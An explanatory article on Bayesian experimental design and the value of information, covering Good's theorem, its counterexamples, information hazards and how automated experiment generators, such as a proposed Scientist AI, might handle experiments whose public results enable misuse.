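# When an experiment's result can do net harm: negative value of information in choosing experiments

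## How a system chooses experiments by what it expects to learn

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with which data to collect. An experimenter on a limited budget has to decide where to put a sensor, or which patients to enrol in a trial, before seeing any results. In Bayesian experimental design, which expresses uncertainty as probability, a system can calculate how much information each possible experiment would provide on average and pick the one that would provide the most. Statisticians developed the method for human scientists, and researchers now also build it into AI systems that propose their own experiments.

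The usual score counts learning as a gain whatever the result is. This does little damage for most experiments, since most results are harmless to know. But a finding about how a disease spreads can help someone who wants to spread it as well as a doctor. Such an experiment may leave the world worse off even though it taught the experimenter something true, in which case its information has negative value for society. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers propose different ways for a system that chooses experiments to deal with this.

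### Hypotheses, priors and results

A hypothesis, written θ, is one of the possible states of affairs that the experimenter wants to tell apart. Before the experiment, the system assigns each hypothesis a probability, and these probabilities form the prior. A design, written d, is an experiment the system could run. A result, written y, is what the experiment shows. A statistical model gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis and design. After observing the result, the system uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into the posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one.

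The system can forecast the result of a design d by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its prior probability. This average is the result distribution, p(y given d), which gives the probability of each possible result y. The system needs this forecast because it must choose a design before seeing the result.

Suppose a firm is unsure whether a new coating stops rust and assigns a 50% probability to each of "the coating works" and "the coating fails". A laboratory test is right 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, so favourable and unfavourable results are equally likely. The posterior probability that the coating works is 90% after a favourable result and 10% after an unfavourable one.

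### Expected information gain

The standard measure of uncertainty for scoring the test is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis and the sum runs over all of them. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and for two hypotheses it is highest when each has a probability of 50%, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

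In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that experimenters choose the design from which they expect the largest fall in entropy. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, trace the present popularity of information-based scores to that paper. The quantity is the expected information gain:

EIG(d) = H(θ) − Σ p(y given d) × H(θ given y, d)

The sum runs over the possible results. The first term is the uncertainty before the experiment, and the second is the uncertainty the system expects to remain afterwards.

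For the coating, the uncertainty beforehand is 0.693 nats, and a perfect test would remove all of it. The test that is right 90% of the time leaves a posterior of 90% to 10%, whose entropy is 0.325 nats, so it gains 0.368 nats. A test that is right 65% of the time is still well above chance, but it gains only 0.046 nats, about a fifteenth of what a perfect test would. The gain therefore falls much faster than the accuracy.

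An equivalent form of the score looks at the results instead of the hypotheses:

EIG(d) = H(y given d) − H(y given θ, d)

This is the mutual information between hypothesis and result. The first term is how unpredictable the result is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would remain, on average, to someone who knew the true hypothesis. In a good experiment, the first term is large and the second is small. The result of a coin toss is very unpredictable, but it teaches nothing about the coating. Knowing the truth about the coating would not help anyone predict the toss, so the two terms are equal and cancel.

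Expected information gain is never negative, but Huan and colleagues stress that this holds only on average, and a single result can leave the experimenter less sure than before. Suppose the firm had started out 90% confident that the coating works, with an entropy of 0.325 nats, and then ran the 90% test. An unfavourable result, which has a probability of 18%, would bring it back to even odds and raise the entropy to 0.693. The far likelier favourable result would cut the entropy to 0.066, so the expected gain is still 0.146 nats. The firm would also learn something from the unfavourable result, namely that it had been too confident. The change in entropy doesn't measure harm, because a result that raises entropy may still be safe to know, and one that settles the question may be dangerous.

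The score is hard to compute because each simulated result needs its own probability under the result distribution, which is an average over all the hypotheses. The direct method therefore runs one loop of simulations inside another. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel and colleagues (2026) point out that this estimate is too high when the inner loop is short. They reuse the same simulated hypotheses in both loops and drop the weaker designs early.

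Automated research systems now use expected information gain to choose experiments. The system described in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) has one AI agent that proposes models of human behaviour and another that criticises them. A separate loop then builds the next experiment one stimulus at a time, always adding the stimulus that raises expected information gain the most. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that choosing the first experiment by expected information gain, calculated from probabilities stated by a language model called Ibis0, yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best policy based on a frontier model. The advantage was uneven, and on one dataset the best Ibis0 policy and the best frontier-model policy tied. When the researchers simply asked Ibis0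 which experiment to run, it did no better than the other models, which suggests that the explicit calculation made the difference.

### Value of information

A person who has a decision to make wants something other than low entropy. The value of information is the expected utility when one can learn before acting, minus the expected utility when one must act without learning. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, writes it with a value function V, which gives the expected utility of the best available action under any set of beliefs. In the notation used here:

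VoI(d) = Σ p(y given d) × V(posterior after y) − V(prior)

The expected value of information cannot be negative for a lone decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule, because they can always ignore the result. Its size depends on the decision they face.

Say the firm gains 10 if it adopts the coating and the coating works, loses 10 if it adopts and the coating fails, and gets 0 if it keeps its old paint. Without a test, adopting has an expected payoff of 0. With the 90% test, the firm adopts after a favourable result, which comes half the time, and can then expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The test is worth 4. Now suppose that a failed coating costs 30 instead of 10. The information gains stay exactly where they were, but the values move:

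| Test | Expected information gain (nats) | Value if failure costs 10 | Value if failure costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.693 | 5 | 5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.368 | 4 | 3 |
| Right 65% of the time | 0.046 | 1.5 | 0 |

The weakest test loses all its value in the last column. The firm would expect to lose 4 by adopting even after a favourable result, so it keeps the old paint whatever the test shows.

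The value of information equals the expected information gain when the decision consists only of stating a probability for each hypothesis and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. José Bernardo justified Lindley's score this way in 1979, as Huan and colleagues recount. Measures of uncertainty other than entropy also correspond to decisions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica's result that any measure of uncertainty is the loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem, provided the measure is concave (so that it falls on average when one learns) and is zero at certainty. A system that maximises information gain therefore acts as if it faced one particular decision, even if nobody faces it.

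*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that there is no limit to how badly the information score can mislead when the real decision is different. The proof uses two unknowns, a fair coin toss and an event with a lower probability, say 10%, and the decision-maker must guess both. Suppose a wrong guess about the coin brings a loss of 0.02 and a wrong guess about the event brings a loss of 1. Revealing the coin gains 0.693 nats and revealing the event gains 0.325, so the score picks the coin. But knowing the coin reduces the expected loss by 0.01, while knowing the event reduces it by 0.1. The chosen test has a tenth of the value of the other, and that fraction can be made as small as one likes by shrinking the loss from a wrong guess about the coin.

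Tuisov also proves that the value of an observation cannot exceed the largest possible loss multiplied by the square root of half the information gain in nats. In the first version of the coating decision, where the largest possible loss is 10, this bound is 1.51 for the 65% test, whose actual value is 1.5. An experiment with very little information gain therefore cannot be worth much to a decision-maker with bounded losses, though a large gain does not guarantee that an experiment is worth anything.

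One remedy is to base the score on a narrower question. Huan and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single sensor is used to help locate the source of a drifting substance. The best positions for learning where the source is lie in a rough ring around the centre of the area. The best position for predicting the later concentration at a particular place is markedly different. Scoring designs for that prediction brings the score closer to what the experimenter cares about, but the score still measures how much the experimenter learns about the chosen quantity.

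### How a Scientist AI would generate experiments

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a detailed plan for automating the whole process. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own, as a safer alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. They argue that research does not need such agents even when it involves experiments. The Scientist AI would assign posterior probabilities to the theories that explain the data so far and use them to answer questions. A second component, the experiment generator, would suggest designs likely to distinguish between those theories.

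There are far too many possible experiments to list and score one by one, so the generator has to learn to find the informative ones.

1. An exploratory version of the current generator samples a candidate design.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to that design from its posterior, so that well-supported theories come up more often.
3. It assumes that this theory is correct and that someone has run the experiment, and samples a result.
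4. It computes the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that result under the sampled theory, divided by its probability under the result distribution. The design and this number become a training example for a neural network that estimates information gain.
5. The trained estimator supplies the reward for the generator. The training method, called GFlowNet, produces a network that samples designs with a probability that rises with their estimated information gain.

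The fourth step works because the average of those logarithms is the expected information gain. In the coating example, the 90% test is right nine times in ten, and the logarithm is then ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. It is wrong one time in ten, and the logarithm is then ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.609. The average is 0.368 nats, as before. A network trained on many such examples can approach that average for each design and then score a new design without repeating the simulations.

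The generator samples designs, so it does not always return the top-scoring one. If its probabilities were proportional to information gain and the three coating tests were the only options, it would propose the perfect test 63% of the time, the 90% test 33% of the time and the 65% test 4% of the time. Humans would then perform or simulate the proposed experiments, the new data would update the posterior, and the cycle would repeat.

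The reward in the fifth step is only information gain. Bengio and colleagues recognize that some informative experiments are dangerous or unethical, and would use the Scientist AI as a separate guardrail to keep the generator from sampling them. Practical costs are easier to include in the score. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores experiments proposed by AI research agents on their expected information gain per unit of cost. Across 60 research scenarios, this measure agreed fairly well with the judgments of 18 people with research experience, with an average correlation of 0.73 within each scenario. But the cost covers set-up, interventions and repetitions, so an experiment with a dangerous result has the same cost as a harmless one of the same size.

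### When other people can use the result

In the coating example, the firm learns the result, makes the decision and bears the consequences. The theory usually assumes this. Tuisov, for instance, considers only cases where gathering information matters solely through its effect on the final decision and the resources it uses, and excludes cases where gathering it changes the outside world. But an experiment whose result reaches other people can change the world before the experimenter has decided anything.

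In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

Suppose a second experiment tests whether a certain change to a virus would make it spread more easily between people. As with the coating test, the prior is 50% and the test is right 90% of the time, so the expected information gain is also 0.368 nats. A system that uses this number as its score would rank the two experiments equally. If a better laboratory could make the virus test right 95% of the time, its score would rise to 0.495 nats and the system would choose it. How should the score change when a likely result could be misused?

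## The view that free information never hurts the one who learns it

One answer is that the score need not change. Whoever runs the virus test knows more afterwards, and so can choose at least as well as before. Any harm comes from somebody else getting hold of the result, which is a reason to be careful about publishing it but not a reason to avoid finding it out. A theorem supports this view. Most writers credit it to the British statistician I. J. Good, although at least three others reached the central idea before him.

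### Where the theorem came from

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who in 1957 attacked the theory that probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and also knows much else about the race. Eclipse's probability of winning given only the fact about the jockey differs from its probability given everything the bettor knows. Both are correct under the logical theory, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes had worried about the same problem decades earlier.

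Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", which treated the puzzle as a question about action. If an observation is free, the expected utility of observing before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing now. Anyone who wants to maximise expected utility therefore has a reason to use all the free evidence they can get.

L. J. Savage, whose decision theory Good used, had already proved a version of the result in 1954. Frank Ramsey had sketched another in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Cambridge in 1986. Torsell adds that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published her own argument in 1931, which later writers on the subject overlooked.

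Hosiasson compared two gamblers who face the same long run of bets, one of whom knows more about each. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins land heads 30% of the time, and the average is 50%. Suppose a gambler wins 1 for calling a toss correctly and loses 1 otherwise. A gambler who can't see the colours expects to break even. One who can see them calls heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to gain 0.6 on each red coin and 0.4 on each blue one. With 40 red coins in every 100, the expected gain is 48 per 100 tosses. Hosiasson's argument covers only repeated bets of this kind and assumes that each sort of coin turns up as often as its probability suggests, whereas Good's proof covers any decision and uses only the person's own probabilities.

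### The proof

Suppose a health agency must decide whether to develop a treatment that has a 50% chance of working. Developing it yields a value of 10 if it works and −6 if it does not, and dropping it yields 0. Without a test, developing it has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so the agency goes ahead. With a perfect test, the agency would develop the treatment only if it works, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the information is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

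Good proved that this difference is never negative, whatever the payoffs and however poor the test. Here u(a, θ) is the utility of action a when hypothesis θ is true.

1. A person who chooses now takes the action with the highest expected utility under the prior: U(now) = max over a of Σ p(θ) u(a, θ), where the sum runs over the hypotheses.
2. A person who looks first will take the best action under the posterior, whatever the result y turns out to be. Averaging over results gives U(look) = Σ p(y given d) × [max over a of Σ p(θ given y, d) u(a, θ)], where the outer sum runs over the results.
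3. By Bayes' rule, p(y given d) × p(θ given y, d) = p(θ) × p(y given θ, d). Multiplying every action's score by the same positive number does not change which action is best, so p(y given d) can move inside the maximum. Define g(a, y) = Σ p(θ) p(y given θ, d) u(a, θ), again summing over hypotheses. Then U(look) is the sum over results of [max over a of g(a, y)].
4. Under any one hypothesis the probabilities of the results add up to one. Adding g(a, y) over all the results therefore gives back the expected utility of a under the prior, and U(now) is the maximum over a of [the sum over results of g(a, y)].
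5. Let a* be the best action for someone who does not look. For every result, the best g(a, y) is at least as large as g(a*, y). Adding these inequalities over the results gives U(look) on the larger side and U(now) on the smaller.

The two quantities differ only in the order of adding and maximising. If the agency's test is right 90% of the time under either hypothesis, the values of g are as follows:

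| Action | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 4.2 | −2.2 | 2 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each result | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

If the agency chooses now, it must pick one of the first two rows and keep it for both results, which gives 2. If it sees the test result first, it can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 4.2, so the test is worth 2.2.

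Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. A government that can choose a different tax regime for each state of the country can do at least as well as one limited to a single national regime, because it can still choose the same regime everywhere. Savage put the point more bluntly, in a passage quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

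A test has no value when the same action is best after every possible result, as with the weakest coating test. A test of the treatment that is right only 60% of the time has no value because developing would still have an expected payoff of 0.4 after an unfavourable result.

The theorem concerns what a person can expect before looking, so a particular result can still leave them worse off. With the 90% test, there is a 5% chance that the treatment works but the test comes out unfavourable. The agency then drops a treatment it would have developed without the test, losing 10 as a result. On average, the gains in other cases outweigh this loss.

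### Why spreading out beliefs cannot lower the average

The result can also be seen geometrically. Let p be the probability that the treatment works. Developing it has an expected payoff of 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, which is a straight line rising from −6 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. Dropping it has a payoff of 0, which is a flat line. The lines cross at p = 0.375. The agency chooses the option with the higher expected payoff, so its best attainable payoff V(p) is 0 up to p = 0.375 and 16p − 6 above that.

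A graph that follows the highest of several straight lines can bend only upwards. Such a graph is called convex, and a straight chord joining any two points on it never lies below it. A test moves the agency's belief from 0.5 to one of several values whose average is still 0.5. The expected payoff with the test is therefore the height of the chord at 0.5, and the payoff without it is the height of the graph there. The perfect test moves the belief to 0 or 1, where V is 0 and 10, so the chord's height is 5 and the graph's is 2. The 90% test moves the belief to 0.1 or 0.9, and the chord's height is 4.2. The 60% test moves it to one of two points on the same straight stretch of the graph, where the chord and graph coincide, so the information is worth nothing.

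Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces a drawing of this kind from Ramsey's manuscript. Ramsey considered a person who chooses the value of a continuous quantity, such as a dose, instead of picking from a short list. The graph then curves everywhere, so any result that shifts the probability at all is worth something.

The geometric argument makes it easier to see that the theorem holds under weaker assumptions than Good's. He assumed that the observer becomes certain of the result, but observers often don't. Suppose a technician glimpses a test strip in bad light and is 80% sure that it shows a favourable result. For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed weighting the two possible posteriors by the observer's confidence in each result. With the 90% test, the treatment's probability of working becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A glimpse that points equally strongly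 the other way brings it to 0.26. If the two glimpses are equally likely, the agency can expect 2.92, so even the glimpse is worth 0.92. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's conclusion holds for this kind of learning in general, with the original theorem as a special case.

Skyrms goes further and drops every assumption about how beliefs change. It is enough that the person regards the coming change as learning, in the sense that, on the supposition that they will end up with certain probabilities, they would adopt those probabilities now. Their present probabilities then equal the average of their possible future ones. Because the expected utility of the best available act is a convex function of the probabilities, the person expects to do at least as well by choosing after the change as by choosing now. The argument even covers someone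 who just sits and thinks about a problem.

For a system that has to rank experiments, it also matters whether a better experiment is worth more than a worse one. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that it is, and explains why by comparing the plans a person can make with and without evidence. A person with no forecast can plan only to carry an umbrella or to leave it at home. A person with a forecast can also plan to carry it only if the forecast is rain, and the more reliable the forecast, the more closely the umbrella can track the weather. The agency could likewise use the 90% test to imitate exactly a test that is right 65% of the time, by reversing the reading at random in about 31% of cases. It could therefore achieve anything with the stronger test that it could with the weaker one. The stronger test is worth 2.2 and the weaker one 0.2. For some pairs of experiments,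 neither can imitate the other, and which is worth more depends on the decision.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof is valid, so any counterexample has to break one of its assumptions. They are these:

- Looking is free. It takes no money, time or opportunity, and it leaves every outcome as good or bad as it was.
- The person has the same actions to choose from after looking as before.
- Looking does not change the state of the world, and the person learns nothing from the fact that they looked.
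- The person will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, and knows this in advance.
- Nobody else responds to the fact that the person has looked, or to what they found.

Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate a test that uses up the thing tested. Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When Abbott asks for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago. Destructive tests in engineering also use up what they test, and engineers treat that loss as a cost of testing.

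It is harder to say whether information is free when the knowledge itself does the harm. In one case that Schwarz discusses in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a person is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would prefer the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel and leave them with the biography. Wheeler reports the standard reply that such apparent exceptions conceal a cost of learning. Bradley and Steele (2016) give this reply about spoilers in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, because knowing the ending directly changes how good the novel is to read. Schwarz's explanation is instead that the reader learns both who the villain is and that they now know it, and the second fact ruins the book. Good's proof leaves out that fact because it treats the reader as learning only the plot.

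The reply about hidden costs is sound for novels, but if any harm that follows from knowing something counts as a cost, the theorem becomes true by definition and rules nothing out. Ye avoids this by calling an experiment free only if neither running it nor its result affects the utility of any outcome in the decisions to come. The theorem then makes a substantive claim, but someone has to check whether a given experiment qualifies as free. Counting the misuse of a virus result as a "cost" of the virus test would preserve the theorem, but the theorem would then offer no assurance that the test is worth running.

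The requirement about updating also means that the agency must allow for its own errors in reading the result. Suppose it has a perfect test but misreads it with probability q, and trusts its reading anyway. Its expected payoff is then 5 − 8q, which falls below 2 once q exceeds 37.5%, and it would do better not to look. If the agency knew its own error rate, looking would not lower its expected payoff, because it could treat the misreading as part of the test's inaccuracy and, at worst, ignore the reading. Skyrms gives other cases, such as a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly about the evidence and then picks the worst action available.

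Ahmed and Salow raise a subtler difficulty, using an unmarked clock face with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A quick look narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions, so someone who sees the hand at 53 learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. This person can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the position is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, neither is worth buying. After looking at a hand on 53, the person thinks it two-thirds likely that the position is even, buys the bet on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand is, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

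Good's proof fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap, and the person cannot tell exactly which piece they have. If they could, they would work out that the hand must be at the middle of the three positions. Some philosophers deny that evidence can be like this, and Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle the matter. The problem seems unlikely to arise in a laboratory that records each result as one entry on a fixed list, since the entry identifies the evidence. In place of Good's advice, Ahmed and Salow recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking when looking is a way of doing that.

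### When looking is itself a sign of something

A stranger group of exceptions involves predictors. In Schwarz's case, a reliable predictor has guessed whether a person will look out of the window to check for rain. If she expected them to look, she put 1 dollar in a black box. If she did not, she put 2 dollars in a white box. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely and may take one box. If they don't look, they take the white box and can expect 1 dollar. If they look, they conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by their estimate before looking has only an even chance of holding 1 dollar. By that estimate, looking halves their expected winnings, whatever the weather.

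This case assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. The rival evidential decision theory judges an act by how good things would probably be given that one performs it, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails there too. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the player would also take a visible thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, since doing so is a sign that it is full. But if they look inside first, they will do better by a thousand dollars if they take both, whatever they see. The predictor will have foreseen this, so looking is a sign that the box is empty, and the theorist declines to look even though looking is free.

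Skyrms argued that the theorem can still hold in causal decision theory if one describes the states of the world in terms of what depends causally on what. Schwarz finds this repair unconvincing and thinks cases like the one with the window count against it. Wheeler argues more generally, citing work by Joseph Kadane, Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish (2008), that many of the puzzles in this literature depend on a link between what a person does and which state of the world they are in, which standard decision theory assumes does not exist.

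That assumption is safe for most experiments. Predicting that a test will be run does not change how easily a modified virus spreads, and a drug's efficacy does not depend on whether the agency is curious about it. Such a link is common when other people watch the experimenter and adjust their own behaviour, but then the problem involves more than one decision-maker.

### People who do not maximise expected utility

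The remaining exceptions concern people who follow a different rule of choice. Bradley and Steele consider someone whose evidence is too weak to settle on a single probability and who uses a set of probabilities instead. Two urns hold 10 marbles each, 10 black and 10 white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between them. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and the person may take a bet that pays 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Without further information, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1.

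Now suppose the person can find out for free which urn the coin selected. That urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black, previously one half, could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. A cautious person who judges each option by its worst expected value will now decline the bet and get 0. Because they can foresee this, they would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) likewise find that information can have a negative value, depending on a person's attitude to ambiguity.

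Bradley and Steele think it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they also think it reasonable to have imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probabilities. They reconcile these views with a more permissive rule of choice, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. This rule sometimes allows a person to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

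Lara Buchak's exception involves attitudes to risk. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that looking for more evidence can be irrational when the gains do not offset the risk of being misled. In her theory, a cautious person gives the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities would. They start from the worst payoff and add each improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Ye works through a case in which the function is the square of the probability, with three states and two lotteries:

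| State | Probability | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The first lottery has a score of 0.28 and the second 0.14, so this person picks the first. Suppose they can learn for free whether state C holds. If it does, both lotteries pay nothing. If it does not, the scores become 1.11 and 1.22, and the person switches to the second. Looking therefore always leaves them with the second lottery's payoffs, which they now rate lower, so they would rather not look. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

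Ye reports an explanation from the economist Peter Wakker, which rests on the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a person who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble that gives A if some event occurs to a gamble that gives B, provided that both gambles give the same thing if it doesn't occur. A person who violates the axiom may prefer one option in advance and another after learning that the event has occurred. Such a person has a reason to stay ignorant, because it keeps them from switching later. Some philosophers count this against the theories that permit it. A defender of Good can accept every calculation above and conclude that the rule of choice is at fault.

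Ye's proposal lets the person keep the rule, as long as they can stick to a plan. Someone who looks at the evidence can still plan to take the first lottery whatever they find, and the person with the urns can still plan to bet whichever urn comes up. Both plans are worth exactly as much as not looking. Free evidence adds plans and removes none, so a person who is certain to carry out the plan that looked best beforehand cannot lose by it. This is Savage's freedom to ignore the observation, but it requires that the person actually be able to ignore it. People often can't, but a designer could build an automated system that follows its original plan.

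### Learning without telling

The single-agent exceptions give little reason to avoid dangerous experiments in particular. They depend on predictors, unusual attitudes to risk or imprecise beliefs, and would apply equally to a test of paint. The virus test is different because the assumption that nobody else responds may fail. Wheeler quotes a textbook by the game theorist Martin Osborne in which information has negative value only when other players know that someone has become better informed. Wheeler rejects the claim that this is the only source of exceptions, mainly because of imprecise probabilities. But Osborne's claim is close to right for an experimenter who has ordinary probabilities and maximises expected utility.

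This suggests a practical policy. If the experimenter can keep results secret, they can choose experiments as freely as before and control only what they release. Releasing a result is simply another action, and the experimenter can decide on it after seeing the result. Write r(y) for the expected change in everyone else's welfare if result y comes out, and suppose the experimenter values other people's welfare as well as their own. An experiment that costs nothing to run then has an expected value of

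VoI(d) + Σ p(y given d) × max(0, r(y))

where VoI(d) is what the experimenter can achieve by using the result privately. Neither term can be negative, because the experimenter releases a result only when doing so helps.

Suppose a public health agency is considering the virus test, whose two results are equally likely. Using the result privately to prepare vaccines is worth 3 to the agency. Announcing that the change does not help the virus spread would be worth 2 to everyone else, since other laboratories could stop studying it. Announcing that the change does help the virus spread would do harm of 20. If the agency had to publish whatever it found, the test would have an expected value of 3 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −6, and the agency should not run it. If it can publish the harmless result and withhold the other, the value is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Outsiders who know that the agency ran the test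 might infer the harmful result from its silence. In that case, the agency can withhold both results, and the test is still worth 3.

Under this policy, the experiment generator in Bengio and colleagues' plan could keep its reward of pure information gain, and the guardrail would screen results before they reach the public instead of screening the generator's designs. This has some merit, because a reviewer who already has the result does not have to predict it. Blocking an experiment also applies one decision to all its possible results, including the useful ones, whereas reviewing results allows a separate decision for each, which by Good's own argument is at least as good.

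The policy covers only harm that comes from other people knowing the result. If the virus itself could escape from the laboratory, the test is not free in Good's sense, and that risk must be counted among its other drawbacks. The experimenter must also be able to use the result without revealing it, because a sudden order for a particular vaccine may reveal as much as a paper. Finally, the experimenter must protect the result from theft and careless disclosure for as long as it remains dangerous.

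## The view that new knowledge can leave a society worse off

Most researchers publish their results, so many people can learn them. Economists and game theorists have studied cases where a whole group learns something and each member then acts in their own interest. In some of these cases, information that is true, free and correctly understood makes every member worse off.

### Why Good's argument fails for a group

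A group's possible beliefs after a test average out to its prior, just as one person's do. If no result would change what any member does, the test does not change expected welfare. Apart from results that are unpleasant simply to know, a public result can do good or harm only by changing what people do.

Write a(p) for the combination of actions that people take when they share the belief p, and w(a, θ) for their total welfare when hypothesis θ is true. Expected welfare at that belief is

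W(p) = Σ p(θ) × w(a(p), θ)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. To get the value of a public experiment, one puts W in place of V in the formula for the value of information.

As long as people's actions stay the same, W is a straight line in the probability p. A lone decision-maker switches to another line only when it is higher, so the graph of V bends only upwards. In a group, each person switches when it benefits them, and the new line may be lower for the group as a whole. The graph of W can therefore drop suddenly or curve downwards. Where a chord across such a stretch lies below the graph, learning lowers expected welfare.

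Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, model a principal who informs an agent with different tastes and then lets the agent choose. The agent picks the option they like best given their updated beliefs, and the principal gets whatever that option is worth to the principal. Suppose a factory owner gets 4 if the manager keeps the old factory and 0 if the manager builds a new one. The manager will build only if at least 70% sure that demand will be high, so at 50% the manager keeps the old factory. A perfect forecast would lead the manager to build half the time, reducing the owner's expected payoff from 4 to 2. The owner could avoid this loss by withholding the forecast or forbidding a new factory. Higashi and colleagues note that a principal sometimes gains by having fewer options, whereas a lone decision-maker never does.

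### A more informative test that does more harm

The same thing can happen with the health agency's treatment, which is worth 10 if it works and −6 if it does not. Suppose a second actor could use the finding in a harmful way that would reduce total welfare by 10, but will try only if at least 70% sure that the treatment works. At the prior of 50%, this actor does nothing, the agency develops the treatment, and expected welfare is 2.

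Now suppose a perfect test is run in public. Half the time, it shows that the treatment works. The agency then gains 10, the second actor does 10 of harm, and the total is 0. The other half of the time, the agency drops the treatment, the second actor loses interest, and the total is again 0. Expected welfare falls from 2 to 0, so the test is worth −2. If the public test is instead right 65% of the time, it can never make anyone more than 65% sure that the treatment works, so the second actor never acts and the agency gets the same small benefit as from a private test.

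| Public test | Expected information gain (nats) | Value to the agency's decision | Expected harm from misuse | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time | 0.046 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.368 | 2.2 | 5 | −2.8 |
| Perfect | 0.693 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

This reverses a famous ranking of experiments that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. In his ranking, one experiment is more informative than another if the second can be imitated by adding random noise to the result of the first, which statisticians call garbling. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, state the theorem that makes the ranking useful. For finite problems, the first experiment is more informative exactly when it is at least as good as the second for every lone decision-maker, whatever they have to decide.

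Blackwell's ranking therefore places the perfect test above the 65% test. But the agency can add noise only to its own reading, and the second actor still sees the clear result. Noise never adds information, so expected information gain always agrees with Blackwell's ranking where the ranking applies. A system that maximises expected information gain would choose the perfect test, with its loss of 2, over the 65% test, with its gain of 0.2.

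Instead of a blunter test, the agency could choose one that always passes a treatment that works and also passes 43% of those that don't. A fail then proves that the treatment does not work, while a pass raises the probability that it works to only 69.9%, just below the second actor's threshold. This test is worth 1.71 and gains 0.256 nats, both higher than for the 65% test. The value of a public experiment depends on which conclusions its result could firmly establish, as well as how much it would reveal overall.

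Experiments that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. If two independent laboratories each run the 65% test and both get favourable results, the probability that the treatment works rises to 77.5% and the second actor acts. Either test alone is worth 0.2, but together they are worth −2.07. A system that scored each experiment separately against the original prior would approve both.

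Whether the test's value is positive or negative also depends on what people believe beforehand. If everyone were initially 75% sure that the treatment works, the second actor would already be misusing it, and expected welfare would be −4. A perfect public test would then be worth 4, because an unfavourable result would deter the second actor and keep the agency from pursuing a useless project.

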